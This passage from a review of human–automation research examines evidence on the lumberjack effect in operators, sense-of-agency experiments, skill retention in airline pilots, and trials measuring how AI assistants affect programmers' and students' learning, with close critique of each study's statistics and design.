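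They then ranked the results of each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Suppose an experimenter compares working without an aid, an aid that analyses the readings, and an aid that also chooses the action. After a failure, people who had no aid do best, those whose aid chose the action come second, and those whose aid only analysed the readings come last. There are three pairs of conditions. In two of them more automation goes with worse performance, and in one it goes with better performance, so tau is (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33. If two conditions did not differ significantly, Onnasch and her colleagues recorded a tie. Averaging across experiments gave these results:

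| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation went with better routine performance and somewhat lower workload, but also with poorer awareness and poorer performance after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) explains the name by comparing automation that is correct and helpful to a standing tree, and its failure to the tree's fall, which is harder when the tree is taller.

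The evidence comes from only nine experiments and is much stronger for the benefit than for the costs. The p-values are one-tailed, which means that the researchers tested only for effects in the direction they expected. A two-tailed test, which covers both directions, would double them, and then only the improvement in routine performance would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The rankings also discard the size of each effect. One-second and one-minute delays count the same if both are statistically significant, and a large effect in a small experiment may not count at all. In a 2005 study by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman, experienced air traffic controllers tended to do better without an aid than with an unreliable one, but the difference had a p-value of 0.14, so the meta-analysis recorded no effect on performance after failure. Onnasch and her colleagues had little choice,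 because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. Their coding may therefore have hidden some harmful effects, and it can't show whether those it found were large enough to matter in a plant.

### From analysing to deciding

In the meta-analysis, each increase in the degree of automation seemed to carry some risk, so no degree was found that brings most of the benefit without a drawback. The results suggested that the riskiest step was from a machine that analyses information to one that selects the decision. Six of the experiments compared systems on either side of this boundary, and for those six the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure.

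The proposed explanation draws on the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember words they have produced themselves better than words they have only read. An operator who chooses an action may similarly remember more about the situation that led her to choose it. At the turbine, if a program predicted the vibration five minutes ahead, she would still have to think about the bearing to decide whether to hold the speed. She would not need to think about it if the program made the decision for her.

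The figure of −0.90 is based on very little evidence. Judging by the correlations published for each experiment, only two of the six measured how well people did the task after the automation failed. The same three researchers in Berlin carried out both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. Both experiments may be sound, but the claim about the boundary needs more independent support.

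*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) tested two levels of automation against manual control. In one, a computer located and identified a target while the pilot kept the final decision to release a weapon. In the other, the computer did everything. Both led to fewer tracking errors than manual control, but pilots responded faster in a separate monitoring task when they kept the final decision. This favors leaving the decision with the pilot, although a fast response while the automation is working does not show that the pilot would recover well after it fails. In the 1999 experiment, by contrast, people were more aware when the computer chose. How much choosing matters probably depends on what else the operator has to do, and the six experiments are too few to settle this.

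### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Fifteen of the 18 experiments used people who were not experts in the task. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that this matters because simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree, so results from one may not carry over to the other. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed operating crews in a simulator that reproduces an entire nuclear plant.

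Eight crews of three worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure-relief system in four conditions, one manual and three in which a computerised procedure system did progressively more of the work. A valve failed in each scenario. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload and the crews' handling of the failed valve did not change significantly. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

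The crews reported a problem that did not show up in their measured performance. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes what appears to be the same experiment, which dates from 2002. Operators rated their out-of-the-loop difficulties as worse with more automation, F(3, 63) = 5.12. An F value compares the differences between conditions with the variation within them, and one this large would rarely arise by chance.

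The same presentation covers three other studies. In one from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, a larger version of the turbine start-up, and operators had to help when something failed. The researchers searched the performance data for signs that a crew had lost track of the plant. They classed 127 cases as in the loop and 17 as probably out of the loop, which experts then examined. They concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur, even though the operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant.

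Another experiment, at the French electricity company EDF, found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness or the handling of failures. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, although a summary in the presentation of the results lists them as licensed operators. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about professional crews than the summary implies.

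In the fourth study, three specialists classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation, and the researchers tried to confirm the ratings by counting what the automatic systems did and for how long. Almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula they used. Whatever laboratory experiments show about the lumberjack effect, a designer can't use it to choose between two real tasks if nobody can say which is more automated.

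### What failed in the simulator

Wickens and three colleagues disputed these conclusions. In their reply, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020; DOA stands for degree of automation), made five objections:

1. The valve failed, but the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself fails.
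2. The measure of situation awareness asked operators which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
3. The operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave them too little weight.
4. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
5. Nobody measured routine performance, so there was nothing to compare performance after the failure with.

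The first objection is serious. An aid that helps crews follow a procedure may well help them deal with a stuck valve, and the crews never had to work without it. But plant faults are among the main reasons for having an operator, so it is useful to know that more automated procedures did not measurably harm the response to one. The line between a plant fault and an automation failure can also be unclear. If a sensor gives a wrong reading, a computer may follow its program perfectly and still do the wrong thing, and the operator has to step in just as if the computer had broken down.

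By a rough calculation, a standard test comparing two conditions with eight crews would detect a real difference four times out of five only if the difference were about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. The test would often miss smaller differences, some of which would matter in a nuclear plant. The crews also met a faulty valve in every scenario, so they probably expected one by the second or third. Despite its realistic simulator, the study therefore has the same problem with frequent failures as the student experiments.

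The small sample cannot explain away the rise in situation awareness, because the result was at the threshold of significance even with eight crews. The objection to the measure is stronger, because operators rated the importance of the readings after each scenario had finished, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning defended the measure on the grounds that it had responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. This shows that it measures something, but doesn't establish that it measures what operators know when a fault occurs.

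Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work is lacking. Wickens and colleagues had accepted that the meta-analysis contained too few studies with real operators, and called its application to real work settings an open issue. The two sides differ mainly over the burden of proof. Jamieson and Skraaning think a prediction should be shown to hold in work like theirs before designers are asked to rely on it, while Wickens and colleagues think one experiment with these weaknesses is not enough to set aside the pattern in the others.

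Other experiments on nuclear procedures have also produced conflicting results. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that more automation improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered situation awareness, much as the lumberjack effect predicts. Yang and colleagues, however, reported in 2012 that people using computerised procedures had the lowest workload and the highest awareness. Displays can differ greatly between computer-based procedures, and one that shows what the computer is doing may make up for some of what the operator loses by not doing it herself.

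Current evidence supports the drawbacks reasonably well for students but does not establish them for professional crews. The studies with professionals are too small to show that experience protects them. In a better test, the procedure system itself would fail once, without warning, after crews had used it long enough to trust it. The test would need far more than eight crews, because each crew can be tested on a first failure only once.

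### Short sessions

Researchers on automated driving can recruit participants more easily than nuclear laboratories can, but the failures they simulate are often just as artificial. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 driving studies in 2024 and found only two in which the failure came from the way parts of the system worked together, such as a sensor feeding wrong information to the computer. Findings about drivers' attention conflict. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, while others found workload similar to that of manual driving. Drivers who look away more often are more likely to take over late, but researchers have to test them with a failure to learn whether they would react in time.

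When failures are randomly timed, participants can learn only how often the aid fails. An operator who has used the same computer for years may know that it works badly during a cold start or with a particular sensor, and watch it more closely in those situations. Laboratory experiments may therefore exaggerate the problem in this respect, even though their frequent failures understate it.

Time matters most when studying loss of skill. Endsley and Kiris listed loss of skill and loss of situation awareness among the possible reasons why people take over badly. Their experiment could test only loss of situation awareness, because students who have just learned a task have little skill to lose and no time to lose it. When these students decide slowly after a failure, they do so because they were not following closely enough to be ready, and they might do as well as anyone after a few minutes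 back in control.

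## Laboratory measurements of the sense of agency

An operator may take over from a machine quickly and still feel that she had little to do with the result. Psychologists measure this sense of agency either by asking people about it directly or by asking them to judge a short interval of time.

### Ratings and clocks

In the direct method, participants rate how strongly they felt they caused or controlled something. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that participants may give the answer they think the experimenter wants. They also answer after the event, when they have had time to work out who must have been responsible. Many psychologists distinguish this considered judgement from the feeling of control people have while acting, which people may notice only when something goes wrong.

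*Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002) introduced the indirect method. People pressed a button, and a tone followed 250 milliseconds later. They used a clock to report when they had pressed the button or, on other trials, when they had heard the tone. They judged the press to be later than it was and the tone earlier, so the two seemed closer together, an effect called intentional binding.

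In an invented example, a participant presses the button at 1,000 ms and the tone sounds at 1,250 ms. People also misjudge the timing of events that occur alone, so the experimenter has already measured her usual errors. She judges a press without a tone 10 ms too early and a tone without a press 15 ms too late. When the press causes the tone, she judges the press to be at 1,010 ms and the tone at 1,220 ms. Compared with her usual errors, the press has shifted 20 ms later and the tone 45 ms earlier, for a total binding of 65 ms. In practice, participants judge only one of the two events in each trial, and researchers average many trials.

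Haggard and his co-authors also used magnetic brain stimulation to make people's fingers move. The effect then reversed, and the movement and the tone seemed further apart in time than they were. The researchers concluded that the brain binds intentional actions to their effects, and others began to use this binding as a measure of the sense of agency.

Experimenters can also leave out the clock and ask people how long the interval between action and effect lasted. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) explains that this method is quicker and suits visually demanding tasks, but doesn't show whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect has shifted. The two methods may not measure the same thing, since Siebertz and Jansen (2022) found no correlation between the two sets of results.

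### Supervising an aircraft

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied both kinds of measure to automation. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in controlling aircraft, watched a simulated aircraft follow its route. When another aircraft got in the way, the computer raised an alert. The participant or the computer then chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel or its automatic equivalent, and engaged it. The researchers compared four levels of automation:

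| Condition | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message reporting success or failure appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms after the command took effect, and participants estimated this delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. After nine trials at each level, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

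With each increase in automation, participants judged the delay to be longer, F(3, 36) = 26.2, and gave lower ratings, F(3, 36) = 46.2. Berberian and his colleagues interpreted the longer estimates as weaker binding and a gradual loss of agency. They also correlated each participant's estimates with their ratings and found an average correlation of −0.84. This correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because each participant contributed only four pairs of numbers. Any two measures that change steadily with the level of automation would correlate strongly, even if they were otherwise unrelated.

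The first three conditions are the most informative to compare because the participant pressed the same button and waited for the same message in each, and only the work before the press differed. The estimates still increased, which suggests that choosing and preparing an action contribute to the feeling of having caused its result. But someone who has just worked out a heading may also have less attention left for timing the delay. The full automation condition is harder to compare with the others because it had no button press, so participants timed the delay from a light and a sound.

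Automation had no significant effect on the estimates at the shortest delay. The researchers suggested that binding depends on the delays people expect in a task, but their experiment did not test this explanation.

### When help increases the feeling of control

In Berberian's task, automation took whole steps away from the participant, but in other experiments people kept acting while a computer improved the result. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people used two keys to steer a dot to a square. When the computer secretly stopped the dot from moving away from the square, people did better and felt more in control. Inoue and colleagues later found the same increase in the feeling of control even when they told participants about the help.

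Ueda and her co-authors varied the amount of help in a task where people used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. If *a* is the level of automation, from 0 to 1, then

displayed error = (1 − *a*) × actual error

If the joystick alone would have left the cursor 100 pixels from the centre, 33 percent automation displayed it 67 pixels away and 90 percent displayed it 10 pixels away. With full automation, the cursor followed the centre exactly, whatever the participant did. The researchers did not mention the automation to participants. Participants had to keep moving the joystick because the cursor disappeared if they stopped for more than a second. Two groups of 30 people each tried six conditions and rated their control and their performance after every trial.

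| Automation | Felt control, compared with manual control |
|---|---|
| 33 percent | Higher |
| 66 percent | No significant difference |
| 80, 85 and 90 percent | No significant difference |
| 95 percent | Lower |
| Full | Lower |

Partial assistance can therefore increase the sense of agency before fuller automation reduces it. Ueda and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency grew with automation and began to decline above 90 percent. Their comparisons support a more limited claim, because only the 33 percent condition had significantly higher ratings than manual control. Ratings may have begun to decline well before 90 percent without yet falling below those for manual control.

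Their main explanation is that people compare the result they expect from an action with the result they see. A small correction is hard to notice, so people take credit for the improvement, but when the correction is large they can easily see that the cursor isn't following their hand.

If the sense of agency depends on getting the result one expects, an operator might continue to feel in control when a machine makes the movement she would have made, even if she contributes nothing. A machine that does the task differently, or better, could weaken the feeling. Neither Ueda nor Berberian compared these two kinds of machine, so this is a guess.

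### When a computer carries out or limits a decision

Didion and colleagues studied what happens when people tell a computer to act. The second of their two online experiments included data from 47 people after exclusions. Each participant pressed a key, a synthetic voice announced "left" or "right", and a character moved that way and won or lost points. In one condition, the participant chose the direction. In the other, the participant pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

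Participants judged the interval between the key press and the voice to be about 42 ms shorter than expected for its length. Their estimates of the interval between the voice and the movement did not differ significantly from what was expected. The researchers concluded that people felt agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome. They had first corrected the estimates for interval length, and this correction alone tends to put estimates for one kind of interval below the expected value and estimates for the other above it. The difference between the intervals is therefore better evidence than either result alone.

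Choosing the direction had no detectable effect on binding but a large effect on the ratings. People mostly said that they had caused the movement when they chose its direction, and that they had not when the computer chose it. The computer's voice followed a script, so the experiment tested giving instructions rather than working with an AI adviser. The loss of the sense of agency over the outcome may not be specific to machines. Pfister and colleagues found in 2014 that people whose action prompted another person to act showed no binding for the final outcome.

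In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a delivery drone in ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the participant's group. The correct action was always available in the first nine situations, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their moral responsibility.

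Participants with one available action felt less responsible, less causally influential and less knowledgeable than the other groups. They made the most accurate decisions because the system had left them only the right action. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in felt responsibility or accuracy. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Refusing could not save the drone, and having the option did little to preserve the sense of responsibility.

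In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people each read one of three accounts of a legal decision. Average ratings of control on a seven-point scale were 5.07 when AI involvement was low, 3.94 when it was moderate and 3.32 when it was high. Ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 between the lowest and highest levels, while ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The accounts described how much authority the human had, so the ratings partly repeat what participants had read.

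The sense of agency may also depend on whose decisions the machine carries out. In a survey of 21 people about household robots, *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) found that a third party's involvement in programming or operating the robot reduced users' sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. Being able to program the robot themselves increased it. The survey is too small to settle much, but it suggests operators might feel more in control of a system trained on their own decisions.

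### What binding measures

Experiments that use binding assume that it reflects agency, but Buehner (2012) argued in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* that it reflects causation. People know that causes and effects usually occur close together, and their perception of time is imprecise. They may therefore judge the interval between two events to be shorter when they believe that one caused the other, regardless of who or what the cause was.

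The Association for Psychological Science's *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time* describes an experiment by Buehner in which people predicted when a light would flash. In one condition they pressed a button that triggered the flash, in another a machine pressed the button, and in a third a different light signalled that the flash was coming. People expected the flash earlier when a button press caused it, with no significant difference between their own presses and the machine's.

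Suzuki, Lush and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using virtual reality in *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019). Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a virtual hand press it by replaying their recorded movements, or saw the button go down by itself. Binding was as strong when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button.

*Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) reports three experiments, with 26 people each, that failed to reproduce this result. In all three, binding was stronger when people pressed the button themselves. In the last and closest replication, the real intervals averaged 467 ms. The average estimate was 378 ms when participants pressed the button, 410 ms when they watched the hand and 411 ms when the button moved by itself. Wiesing and Zimmermann concluded that intention does matter. Their data did not support their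 suspicion that people's tendency to guess near the average interval had hidden the difference in the earlier study. Differences in hand-tracking equipment are another possible explanation.

However, their result doesn't isolate intention, because someone who presses a button also feels her finger move and so has better information about when the press happened. Timing could also explain the reversal under brain stimulation. In *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency*, a longer delay in perceiving an involuntary movement produces the reversal without any role for intention.

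One compromise view is that any cause produces some binding and a person's own action adds to it. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* cites adult studies for and against this extra effect. The compromise fits Wiesing and Zimmermann's results but not those of Suzuki and his colleagues.

A purely causal account also has to explain Berberian's findings, since the same button press caused the same message in three of the four conditions. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* proposes that automation weakened people's perception of the causal link itself. Either way, the conclusion that participants felt less agency still holds, because their ratings also fell.

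Two further findings cast doubt on using binding to monitor operators over time. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025) found that binding can weaken as people learn when to act, though only under certain conditions. A decrease in an operator's binding over several months might therefore come from practice. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding was related to the sense of agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer.

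### Feeling, control and intervention

People can feel in control without having control. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) had people press a key to stop a moving circle. They told participants that on 86 percent of trials the circle would stop automatically, whatever they did. On those trials, people felt more in control if the circle flashed when they pressed the key. A turbine display that lit up whenever the operator touched it might make her feel more in control without letting her change anything. In the drone experiment, participants with several actions to choose from felt more responsible than those with one, even though none of those actions could have prevented the final crash.

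People can also feel less like the cause of an outcome that still depends on them. When Berberian's computer chose and set the heading, participants still had to press the button for it to take effect, but they felt less like the cause of the manoeuvre than when they had done the earlier steps themselves. An operator who approves each step of a turbine start-up is in a similar position.

Binding can't measure every such case, because it requires an effect that follows within seconds, and a caseworker may approve an application weeks before anyone sees the consequences. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* proposes, as a hypothesis for future experiments, that AI suggestions will weaken people's feeling of having made a decision while leaving outcome-based measures unchanged.

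Ueda and colleagues note that researchers have proposed loss of agency as a cause of the out-of-the-loop performance problem. None of the experiments described here tested this by making the automation fail and checking whether people who felt less agency were worse at intervening. Berberian and colleagues left the relation between agency and performance to future research.

The joystick experiment comes closest to testing whether the feeling of control itself matters. The computer recorded where each participant's own movements would have put the cursor, and in the sample recordings these positions were further from the target when there was more assistance. A later analysis found that people felt less control when the gap between their own tracking and the displayed tracking was larger. But the gap may have caused the loss of feeling rather than the reverse, and participants had little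 reason to steer carefully while the cursor they saw was following the target well. To test the effect of the feeling directly, researchers would have to change it while keeping the automation the same, perhaps with a flash like Nakashima and Kumada's, and then make the automation fail.

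## Skill tests of pilots, programmers and students without their aids

Most participants in the takeover experiments had only just learned the task, so they had little skill to lose. Airline pilots learned to fly by hand years ago and have since spent much of their time supervising an autopilot. A simulator with the automation turned off can show what they can still do. But researchers cannot assign pilots to careers with or without automation, so they have had to test pilots whose working lives already differed.

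Researchers have run trials with programmers and students that randomly assign who gets an AI assistant. These trials are better evidence of cause and effect than studies without random assignment, but they lasted between 15 minutes and a school term, and most tested people who were still learning.

### Sixteen pilots without their computers

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, all volunteers, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots had spent about three quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and automatically starts each new leg of a planned route. A second pilot working with the researchers carried out any routine task the participant delegated but gave no advice and never pointed out a problem.

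In one set of flights, pilots followed a route supplied by the computer with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director showing them how to steer, and by hand without one. The researchers counted an error whenever a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. While arriving at the airport, pilots missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot, 11 of 48 with the flight director and 7 of 48 without it. These differences were not statistically significant. Pilots had more trouble when they abandoned a landing and climbed away, a busier task in which they missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds by hand.

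Casner and his colleagues considered these skills rusty but largely intact. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, so the skills had apparently lasted with very little use.

The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer. All had trained extensively in this method, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly. Later in the flight, four didn't set the final approach course printed on their chart, and seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

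Some of these errors followed from others. The four pilots who set the wrong course were among the seven who missed the point for abandoning the landing, so adding up the errors exaggerates how often pilots lost track. Most pilots could operate the old equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what they had to do next, which the computer normally does for them.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument failures, then made three instruments fail. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots reacted in each way.

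| Faulty instrument | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Strayed from the assigned path or neared a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| All airspeed indicators | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, but many kept following the faulty instrument. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest. The pilots knew they were in an experiment and may have expected trouble, so pilots on an ordinary flight might be slower to notice a fault.

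About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose them if their minds wander. But with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.8. Daydreaming during the test may also cause errors directly, even in pilots who have kept their skills.

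Casner and his colleagues hadn't tested the same pilots earlier and had no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so their experiment can't show directly that anyone's skill declined. They relied partly on a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency, had them stop flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

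The 747 pilots showed the same pattern, so skill loss is a likely explanation for their navigation errors. But Mengelkoch's pilots had stopped flying altogether, while the 747 pilots had flown more than 600 hours in the past year and could watch the computer navigate whenever they flew.

### Recent practice and career experience

*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) compared pilots who had done different amounts of hand-flying. The 66 participants flew the Boeing 737 for the same airline and had all just passed a regular licence check. In a simulator, they had to approach a runway in cloud and a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. They could not see the runway at the lowest permitted height, so they had to climb away.

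An examiner judged that 78 percent of the pilots met the handling standard the airline wanted and that the rest were weaker but tolerable. A second examiner also scored 16 of the flights, and the two agreed closely. Ebbatson also recorded how smoothly the aircraft kept to its path and how the pilots moved the controls.

Pilots had flown between zero and ten approaches by hand in the previous month, three on average. Those who had flown more of these kept a steadier speed on the approach. The correlation was −0.44 after adjustment for total flying hours, so recent practice was associated with about a fifth of the variation in steadiness. Total flying hours alone were not significantly related to any measure of performance. Pilots who had spent more of their careers in less automated aircraft moved the controls differently, but they did not keep the aircraft closer to its path.

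Ebbatson concluded that recent hand-flying matters more than career experience, because it had more significant correlations with performance. That count is misleading because, judging by the published p-values, he used a one-tailed test for recent practice and a stricter two-tailed test for career experience. With two-tailed tests for both, five of the 12 correlations with recent practice would remain significant, compared with six for career experience. The correlation for speed would still be significant, and it is the most useful because it concerns what the aircraft did, not just how the pilot moved the controls. But it is also the strongest of dozens Ebbatson calculated, and the strongest of many correlations tends to overstate the real relationship.

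Pilots also have some choice about when to turn the autopilot off. Skilled hand-flyers may do it more often because they enjoy it, while weaker pilots may avoid it in front of a colleague. Ebbatson acknowledges that pilots' attitudes probably affected how much they practised. Some told him they were in a "catch 22" because turning the automation off increased the risk of straying outside the airline's limits, but leaving it on let their skills decay. When he asked all 66 pilots about their own flying, 77 percent said that automated aircraft had made it worse.

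### Long-haul and short-haul crews

Pilots have much less choice about practice that depends on their routes. A short-haul pilot may make 16 or 17 landings a month and a long-haul pilot only two or three. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann used this difference to study 126 airline pilots, who each flew a precision approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path. Whether pilots flew long-haul or short-haul predicted their performance better than any other factor, and recent practice predicted it better than total experience or the time since flight school.

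Haslbeck and Hoermann selected the pilots at random, which prevents the most confident from volunteering. But pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul flying, so the two fleets could differ in more than recent practice. If a long-haul captain of 52 flies a worse approach than a short-haul first officer of 28, the cause could be his lack of recent practice, but it could also be his age, the decades since he left flight school, his heavier aircraft or possible jet lag. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) had a similar problem. It compared 57 Airbus pilots with opposite levels of both practice and training, so it could not show how much each contributed.

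*Flying the Needles* improved on this by comparing pilots of the same rank, both captains and first officers, across the long-haul and short-haul fleets. Pilots of the same rank are usually closer in age, so a difference in skill between them is more likely to come from their work. Matching them by rank does not remove the differences in their aircraft and schedules.

Crews in both fleets in *Flying the Needles* fly highly automated aircraft. The long-haul pilots had less practice mainly because their flights were longer, although the paper's subtitle attributes the loss of skill to flight deck automation. Even without an autopilot, these pilots would make only a few landings a month, though they would hand-fly for hours in between. The results are therefore good evidence that hand-flying gets worse without practice, but they don't show how much of the lost practice is due to automation.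 They can be consistent with Casner's finding that hand-flying lasts well, because Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations from an ideal path, while Casner counted only errors large enough to matter in operation.

### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when an AI assistant helps them. The participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python at least once a week for over a year. None knew Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code for programs that handle several tasks at once. The researchers asked each engineer to write two features using Trio, and randomly assigned them to work either by hand or with an AI assistant that could supply the complete code on request. They told participants to work as quickly as possible and to expect a quiz afterward.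 Nobody could use AI during the quiz.

The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the group without it. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the ability that someone supervising an AI programmer would need most. The group with AI finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, but this difference was not statistically significant.

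The AI company Anthropic, which ran the trial and sells coding assistants, gives two likely reasons for these results. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to the assistant, which used up much of the time it saved. Participants without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them, and Anthropic thinks this taught them to find errors.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they used it:

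| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
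| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69 percent, slightly better than the group without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that these comparisons do not show cause and effect. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and an engineer who asks good questions about a concept may already be better at learning new tools, so asking for explanations may not be the reason for the higher scores. The group with the highest score also contained only two people.

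The quiz came immediately after the task, so it doesn't show how much either group would remember a month later. An engineer using Trio at work would also have more than half an hour to learn it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes skills people already have from skills they are still forming, and places this trial between the two because the participants were experienced in Python but new to Trio. The researchers did not test the participants' existing skill in Python. An engineer could keep all her knowledge of Python and still finish the day unable to check code that uses Trio.

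### School students with two kinds of assistant

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial at a high school in Turkey. It took place in autumn 2023 and involved nearly a thousand students in about fifty mathematics classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and they then took an exam without notes or a computer. Each exam problem was very similar to a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

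The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions during practice. Some students had only their textbooks and notes, others also had an open assistant that worked much like ChatGPT, and the rest had a guided assistant. Both assistants used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The researchers gave the guided assistant the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told it to offer hints without revealing the answer.

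During practice, students with the open assistant scored 48 percent higher than those with only books, and students with the guided assistant scored 127 percent higher. In the exam, the open-assistant group scored 17 percent lower than the books-only group, while the guided-assistant group scored about the same. In the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the books-only group's average exam score was about 32 out of 100, and the open assistant lowered scores by 5.4 points. The standard error was 2.2 points, so the true loss could plausibly have been from about 1 to 10 points. For the guided assistant, the estimated loss was 0.4 points, and the data would fit a loss of up to about 3 points or a gain of up to 2.

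The guided assistant more than doubled students' practice scores and prevented the measured harm, but it did not help them learn more than a textbook did. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have badly overestimated both assistants' effect on learning. The students also misjudged it: those with the open assistant did not think they had learned less, and those with the guided assistant thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they had.

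The open assistant gave a correct answer only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked it for solutions, so it could have taught students wrong methods. Bastani and her colleagues checked whether students did especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions the assistant often got wrong. They found no significant effect from the assistant's logical errors and only weak evidence of an effect from its arithmetic errors. They concluded that the main problem was that students used the assistant as a "crutch", since the students' most common message was a request for the answer.

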